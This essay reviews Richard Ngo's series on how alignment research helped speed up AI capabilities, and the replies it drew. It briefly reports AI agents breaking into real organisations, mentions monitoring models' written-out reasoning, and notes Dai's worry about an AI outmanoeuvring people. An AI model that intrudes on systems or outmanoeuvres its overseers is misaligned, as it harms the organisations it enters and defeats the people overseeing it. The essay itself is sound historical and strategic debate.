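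It is unclear how long MIRI kept to the plan. Dai thinks MIRI was still following it in 2016. He remembers no clear retraction until much later, and someone who worked there from 2015 to 2017 told him that MIRI was recruiting for a serious push toward AGI. He adds that by then MIRI was moving toward a narrower aim, an AI that would carry out one limited task big enough to prevent disaster. Another LessWrong member doubted that the plan had lasted so long, since Yudkowsky has said he did his crying in 2015, when he apparently lost hope. Both accounts can be true, since an organisation can keep trying after its founder has lost hope. In 2017 Yudkowsky still wrote that success "essentially has to go through trusting me or Nate Soares".

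### From safety research to ChatGPT

Ben Landau-Taylor made this charge against the whole movement in a 2025 essay, *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*. He argued that the people most afraid of AI had helped to bring it closer, and he saw little merit in their newer plan to slow it down. One reader on the EA Forum accepted the first point, saying that AI safety had achieved the opposite of its goals by helping to start an arms race in which the West isn't even far ahead. But the reader defended slowing down, arguing that if AI is dangerous, it will probably do a lot of damage before it can kill everyone, and slower progress gives people more time to learn from each accident. This is plausible, and AI agents did break into real organisations in 2026, but it assumes that early accidents are similar enough to the fatal one to teach people how to prevent it.

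Ngo's *What just happened?* (2026) makes the case in much more detail, as part of a planned series of five posts on the last decade of alignment research. Ngo argues that the field planned to advance alignment faster than capabilities but mostly did the reverse. He calls this pessimization, the tendency to bring about the opposite of one's stated goals.

Ngo's history starts with Yudkowsky introducing DeepMind's founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg to Peter Thiel, whose firm invested in the company. Elon Musk and Sam Altman, worried about the dangers of AI, started OpenAI. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in exchange for a seat on its board, while giving almost $10 million to university groups and $3.75 million to MIRI. Ngo thinks Holden Karnofsky, who made these decisions, trusted prestige too much. Karnofsky had heard MIRI's arguments in 2007 and set them aside for eight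 years, partly because few impressive people endorsed them. After he changed his mind, most of the money still went to prestigious institutions rather than to the people who had been right early.

Alignment researchers including Paul Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and Jan Leike then worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. The researchers saw this as a first step toward helping people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The technique also turned erratic text generators into useful assistants.

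At OpenAI the work led to InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that follows instructions. By 2021 John Schulman was working on WebGPT, which could browse the internet. He presented it partly as alignment work, because a model that can look things up may be more honest. Several safety researchers joined him. A researcher from the team later described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web".

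Safety arguments also helped make the models bigger. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, said that researchers needed a language model strong enough to discuss human values with them, and he led the effort to train GPT-3 on 10,000 chips. Irving moved to DeepMind, which had paid little attention to language models, and started work on its first one. After Amodei left to found Anthropic, its first paper described building a helpful assistant as a way to "tackle alignment directly".

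Christiano shared Shah's worry about overhang but concluded that it was another reason to hurry, because fast progress now would use up the easy improvements and make later progress slower and less sudden. Ngo objects that people applied this argument to whichever part of AI they wanted to speed up. One group improved algorithms and assumed that a shortage of chips would hold AI back later, while another invested in chips. Altman told Ngo that faster work on algorithms would prevent a dangerous surplus of computing power. Ngo later heard that Altman was planning to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would help create such a surplus.

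Ngo argues that people who keep producing the opposite of what they intend shouldn't have great power, and neither should a community that doesn't hold them accountable. He doesn't claim to know that speeding up AI was bad for the world, because he says that would require predictions nobody can make reliably.

### How small contributions add up

Ngo thinks the main error was treating an outcome as inevitable, concluding that one's contribution to it hardly matters, and so becoming a major cause of it. His leading example is the email in which Altman proposed OpenAI to Musk. Altman wrote that humanity almost certainly couldn't stop itself from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first".

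Suppose dangerous AI is ten years away and ten groups each speed up progress by 2%. One group alone would bring it forward by about ten weeks. Together, the ten groups would speed up progress by about 22%, because their effects compound (1.02^10 is about 1.22). Dangerous AI would then arrive after 8.2 years, nearly 22 months early.

Small effects that add up are not in themselves a reason to stop. If each group's safety work is worth more than the ten weeks it loses the field, the ten groups may do good together. The calculation fails when groups treat ten weeks as nothing, or when they learn the same things as one another. Suppose each group learns as much as safety researchers would otherwise learn in four months. Each group's work then looks worthwhile on its own. But if their findings overlap so much that together they learn only eight months' worth, the field has lost nearly two years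 and gained only eight months of research.

Believing that a technology is inevitable leads to a worse mistake. Suppose it takes only one of the ten groups to build a popular chatbot. Each group expects the others to build it anyway, so it assumes its own work makes no difference and goes ahead. If outsiders would have needed another three years, the ten groups together have brought the chatbot forward by three years, even though each calculated that it had changed nothing. If outsiders would have needed only three months, the groups were nearly right to think the chatbot was inevitable.

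The argument therefore depends on who the outsiders were. According to *What just happened?*, the most likely makers of something like ChatGPT, other than OpenAI, were also led or staffed by people who said they cared about alignment and expected someone else to do it. But Ngo disagrees with the journalist Karen Hao, who thinks only OpenAI could have produced the race to build giant models. He argues that somebody would have built them eventually because computing power kept getting cheaper. On his account, the community made powerful language models arrive earlier by an unknown number of years, which could be one or ten.

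People can also underestimate their contribution. Open Philanthropy's $30 million was 3% of the $1 billion that donors pledged to OpenAI, but about 23% of the $133 million in donations that, according to TechCrunch, OpenAI received.

One reader thought Altman's email was a pretext for pursuing his ambitions rather than a mistake. If so, better reasoning would not have stopped him, though it might have stopped people from helping him.

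### How well the history holds up

The strongest parts of Ngo's account come from public documents, including Altman's email, records of Open Philanthropy's grants and the papers on RLHF. Court papers from Musk's lawsuit against Altman also show that OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, wrote in 2016 that it would make sense to become less open as AGI got closer. They show too that Hassabis used an essay by Scott Alexander to challenge Musk over the plan to make AGI open. OpenAI's founders therefore heard the main safety objection early and went ahead.

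Motives are harder to establish. Ngo often relies on his memory or what colleagues told him, and he published the first post without showing it to most of the people he names. He has already had to make corrections, including withdrawing a claim that Amodei had been unwilling to hold back a paper showing how predictably models improve with size. Christiano told Ngo that he had opposed making GPT-2 bigger, although Sebastian Mallaby's book on DeepMind lists Christiano among those who favoured it.

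How much RLHF mattered to ChatGPT's success is also in dispute. Christiano thinks OpenAI could have had much the same effect by training the model on examples of good conversations instead. Ngo replies that people preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of a model over 100 times its size, which he says had been trained on such examples. But the larger model in the InstructGPT paper's comparison was ordinary GPT-3, which had no such training. The paper does report that RLHF improved on training with examples alone, so Ngo is probably right that RLHF helped, but by less than his comparison implies.

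He plans a later post on the fear that kept people from speaking out. Other people's testimony supports part of his story. A former member of DeepMind's communications and policy staff replied that when they started in 2018, the company advised researchers to respond to questions about extinction by calling such talk unhelpful alarmism from science fiction. The former employee said that changing this took months of internal argument, blamed middle managers who didn't know that AGI might come soon, and said things improved steadily.

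Ngo also has a personal stake. He now works on agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an ideal agent would reason and choose, and he recommends it as the only branch of alignment research that is reliably good to promote. He writes in *Richard Ngo's Shortform* that an alignment organisation called Resolution offered him a job in this field, then withdrew it shortly before the series appeared, out of concern that his political opinions would put off other recruits. He says he was already working out his criticisms by then. He had accepted the job without pressing his worry that Resolution's plan to automate alignment research would speed up AI capabilities. He calls this a significant mistake and an example of a failing he often warns others about.

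### Whether another plan would have done better

One of the best objections to this charge is that capabilities were easier to advance than alignment. A company can see whether a chatbot has improved, and customers will pay for the improvement. Nobody can yet check whether a method would keep a much more capable system safe. Telling people that AGI matters will also lead some of them to race toward it, because they don't believe the warnings or because they hope to win and then make AI safe. If every available plan would have run into these problems, the field's poor results don't show that it chose badly.

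This objection explains why alignment fell behind, but it excuses some choices more than others. Almost any effort to warn people about AGI would have attracted a few who wanted to build it, but people who feared AGI did not have to fund OpenAI or help train its largest models. Judging those decisions depends on what would have happened to the companies without that funding and help.

Many people in AI safety think the world is better off with Anthropic, because without safety-minded companies the leaders might have been firms that did less alignment research and would never support a pause. Ngo answers that this reasoning can be circular, since a company that believes it will use power well concludes that losing ground to its rivals would be bad for the world, and so avoids making any large sacrifice for safety. He would think better of Anthropic if it had made scientific breakthroughs in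 alignment, because their benefit wouldn't depend on the company's good opinion of itself.

Sam Marks, who leads an Anthropic team working on how to supervise very capable AI, gave the most useful reply. He said he would have made the same choices as Christiano, so if those choices made things worse, he should change what he works on. But he wanted the benefits counted as carefully as the harms. Current AI systems could do a great deal of damage and mostly don't. They write out something like their reasoning in ordinary language, which people can monitor. They are also of some use for work whose results nobody can check automatically, including much safety research, though they could have been useless for it. Marks thinks these advantages probably owe a lot to the decision to build AI from language models. He agreed with Ngo that the arguments about overhang now look bad or half-baked.

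Ngo accepts that many things have gone better than he expected, but attributes most of this to luck. He compares the situation to the years before the First World War, when each country could give sensible-sounding reasons to arm. Marks suggested that some safety researchers might be more like engineers who make weapons more accurate, which spares civilians but also makes the army more effective. Ngo liked the comparison and extended it to a peace movement whose leaders take such jobs. In his scenario, their accurate weapons attract hundreds of billions of dollars in new investment, and eventually nobody can tell which members of the movement are still trying to prevent the war.

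The comparison doesn't settle the matter, because accurate weapons might still save more lives than are lost because of the extra investment. Marks wants an estimate of this, while Ngo thinks nobody can make one reliably. That is a reasonable ground for doubting people who say they know their work at an AI company does good, and equally for doubting anyone who says it does harm.

Another reply applied Wei Dai's argument about legible problems to safety work that companies find commercially useful. Someone answered that a problem can be obvious enough for a company to work on it but not obvious enough for the whole world to stop until somebody solves it, so extra research on such a problem could still prevent a disaster.

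### Whether MIRI's plan would have failed gracefully

Wei Dai mainly objects that Ngo blames Karnofsky but not MIRI. Ngo thinks Open Philanthropy should have given MIRI far more money in 2016. Dai argues that the money would have funded a small team's attempt to build a world-changing AI. He thinks people in general are bad at strategy and philosophy, including the founders of AI safety.

Ngo replied that MIRI's plan could have failed without doing much damage. MIRI intended to understand how agents work before building anything powerful. If the mathematics proved too hard, it would stop there and the world would be about as safe as before. OpenAI's plan involved building larger models before anyone understood them, so it produced more powerful AI whether or not the safety research succeeded. MIRI also kept much of its research private because it feared helping the people who were building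 AI.

Dai asked Ngo to suppose that the first step had succeeded. This is the right test, because if a plan stops early, its record shows only that its early stages are safe. A team that understood agents and believed it was in a race would have been strongly tempted to build one. It could have made a mistake about what the AI should value, with no time to correct it. Ngo expects that a team with such deep understanding would also have become much less confused about strategy. It might have, but a team can understand how a mind works without knowing what it should want or whether a rival laboratory is about to finish.

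MIRI's research, at least, seems to have failed in the fairly harmless way Ngo describes. One early contributor to agent foundations now says the field has little connection to the AI systems that companies are building, and values it mainly as an extremely enjoyable branch of mathematics and philosophy. A field like that is unlikely to speed up AI, but it may not make AI safer either.

If the research did succeed, it could have the same problem Ngo sees elsewhere, because, as other commenters pointed out, a real theory of intelligence would probably help people build AI as well as align it. Earlier theories of rational choice, for example, arguably gave AI researchers the idea of training a system to maximise a reward. Ngo believes that deep understanding would help alignment more, but he admits that he hasn't yet explained why in a way that would persuade a sceptic. Until he does, the case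 for his preferred research rests on its advancing alignment more than capabilities, the kind of claim he distrusts when others make it about their own work.

### Four current strategies

Ngo thinks the community is now repeating its mistakes. He names four current strategies, which the last post in the series will discuss:

| Current strategy | The earlier mistake it resembles |
|---|---|
| Convincing the US government to take AGI much more seriously | Alerting Silicon Valley to AGI, which led to OpenAI |
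| Alignment research that closely resembles capabilities research, especially building AI systems to do alignment research | RLHF and WebGPT |
| Trusting Anthropic too much | Trusting OpenAI too much |
| Giving up clear thinking about politics in order to fit in | Adopting the ideas of mainstream AI researchers in order to fit in |

*Did the alignment community underestimate its power* sympathises with the second and fourth criticisms but disputes the others. Its author thinks alerting the US government is one of the few ways to restrain a careless company such as Musk's xAI. The author also thinks trusting Anthropic may be a mistake only if somebody has a better plan, and can't find one.

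The essay also objects more broadly that people may not have underestimated their power as much as Ngo thinks. If safety-minded employees needed to make up half of a company's staff to win a dispute, but made up only 5%, they would lose however bravely they behaved. They should first recruit more people or agree on a pledge that takes effect once enough of them have signed. Similarly, if OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind had all agreed to stop at a certain level of capability, they would still have had to decide what to do about rivals close behind. In July 2024, Meta's best public model was one point behind Anthropic's on one index of capabilities.

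Ngo would find the charge easier to answer if the companies had tried to make a joint commitment. If Meta had caused it to collapse, that would have shown that the field lacked power. Instead, each company wrote its own safety policy with its own conditions, which made it easy for each to point to the others.

### Strategies that gather power

In 2024 Ngo argued that the AI safety community is "structurally power-seeking". He meant that its strategies tend to bring it money, influence over governments and positions in important companies, whatever its members' motives. Outsiders can't easily distinguish this from ordinary ambition, so they resist it.

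Plans to gain influence now and use it for safety later can also backfire because people can see whether the plan has gained influence, but nobody can check for years whether that influence will be used for safety. Meanwhile, the people carrying out the plan benefit. In *Stephen Fowler's Shortform*, Fowler similarly argues that companies very rarely choose to turn down huge profits and power, so a donor should have expected OpenAI to break any altruistic promise that became expensive to keep. He wants objective third parties to re-examine the other major decisions of those involved in the grant to OpenAI, including Karnofsky and Christiano.

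The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit doubts that people will stop seeking power just because someone tells them to. In early 2023 his research group in Prague listed several ways to make language models more capable, such as giving them space to write out their thoughts. The group decided not to publish the list and continued with theoretical work. It got almost no credit for this and had trouble keeping staff and raising money. The community admires Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and warned the public about it, but someone with even better judgement might never have joined OpenAI, and few people would then have heard of them.

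Ngo answered that a few people who resist these incentives can make it easier for others to resist them. He accepts that the group may stay small at first, as the early rationalists did. Kulveit's example suggests that it might stay small for a long time, since anyone can claim to have had a dangerous idea and kept quiet about it. Funders could help by funding good theoretical work from groups with no connection to the big companies, whether or not those groups can prove what they gave up.

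### Better strategy, policies for the field, or plain rules

Each diagnosis supports a different remedy:

| Main cause of the harm | Remedy it supports |
|---|---|
| People, including MIRI, are bad at strategy | Better strategic reasoning, and plans that can survive a serious mistake |
| Each group counted only its own small effect | Choosing as if for the whole field |
| People talked themselves into work that brought money and status | Simple moral rules |
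| Strategies rewarded people for gaining power | Outside scrutiny, and support for people who turn power down |
| Capabilities were easier to advance under any plan | Outside limits on AI development, since better choices by safety researchers would change little |

If people are bad at strategy, as Dai believes, anyone who tries to improve strategic reasoning has to rely on the same faulty reasoning. One suggestion is to build AI tools that help groups of people think strategically. Dai thinks that making AI better at strategy could be very important but is also dangerous, since the same ability would help an AI that wanted to outmanoeuvre people. A safer remedy, which needs no new ability, is for planners who expect to be wrong to prefer plans like the first stage of MIRI's, where failure would do little harm, over plans that require someone to build powerful AI before learning whether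 they were right.

Ngo's remedy is to choose as if one were also deciding for many other people. He argues that others may copy the choice, that people with similar views are likely to reach the same one themselves, and that underestimating one's influence is more dangerous than overestimating it. He compares someone who does otherwise to an investor who thinks the stock market is in a bubble but plans to sell just before it bursts. Such an investor makes the bubble bigger and usually misjudges when to sell.

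This remedy works well in the example of the chatbot. No group can delay the chatbot by withdrawing alone, but a group that asks what all ten should do will see that withdrawing together could delay it by three years. The remedy helps less when outsiders are only three months behind. A policy that keeps everyone who fears AI out of AI companies also leaves those companies to people who don't fear it. Somebody still has to estimate what outsiders will do, and people originally got that estimate wrong or skewed it in their own favor.

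Choosing for the whole field also conflicts with how effective altruists learned to reason about other causes. For a charity that distributes bed nets, it makes sense to ask how much good the next dollar does, because one donor's nets hardly affect other people's decisions. Ngo thinks this reasoning isn't very useful in AI safety, where the main shortage is of talented people and money often can't persuade them to change what they work on. A respected researcher who joins OpenAI also affects other people's decisions, by signaling to them that it is a good place to work.

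A commenter on Ngo's series suggested the much simpler approach of asking a five-year-old what to do. In the commenter's view, people should tell the truth, not hide their views, and not speed up AI or found companies that do. The commenter doesn't generally defend conventional morality, but thinks these rules would have worked better for AI than the field's clever plans.

The rule against founding such companies would have been clear enough to stop Anthropic, and OpenAI too if its founders had accepted it. The rule against speeding up AI is much vaguer. Christiano could honestly have thought that RLHF was safety research, and Marks thinks almost any progress in alignment will make AI more commercially valuable. Another commenter asked whether people should also stop using ChatGPT, or stop talking about superintelligence in case that attracts investors.

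People can also bend rules to suit themselves. Someone who wants to keep a job may decide that honesty forbids lying but permits silence, while someone else thinks it requires correcting every false impression. Both can claim great integrity and think the other has none. A commenter replied that a rule is still harder to bend once a community has lived by it for years. Anyone who breaks a well-known rule has to explain why, whereas someone who judges only by consequences can always say that new evidence has changed the calculation, and others can't easily tell whether it has.

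People have also followed terrible rules with a clear conscience. One reader recalled that the writer Thomas Carlyle called economics the "dismal science" while defending slavery against economists and utilitarians. Plain rules therefore work best where almost everyone agrees on them and the main danger is temptation, such as rules against lying to the public or hiding one's fears to please an employer. They work worst on new questions, such as whether to publish a method that makes AI both safer and more useful.

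Ngo often prefers inaction when the effects of acting are hard to predict, because it is usually the more robust strategy. This preference would have kept safety researchers from helping to build ChatGPT. It might also have kept MIRI from starting its campaign for an international halt, whose effects are at least as hard to predict. Ngo is more enthusiastic about campaigners for a pause than about the rest of the field because they have the courage to oppose the companies. However, he worries that some of their proposals would concentrate power.

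Ngo's most practical suggestion would help under any of these diagnoses. In *What just happened?*, he asks people to state publicly which beliefs their major decisions depend on, and to say so when one turns out to be false or they no longer rely on it. Someone who joins an AI company to restrain it could write down which company actions would make them resign. Ngo thinks if Amodei had publicly discussed an intention not to push AI capabilities forward, Anthropic's staff and supporters would have found it much easier to respond when the company began pushing them forward. By Ngo's count, no employee has publicly resigned over the change.
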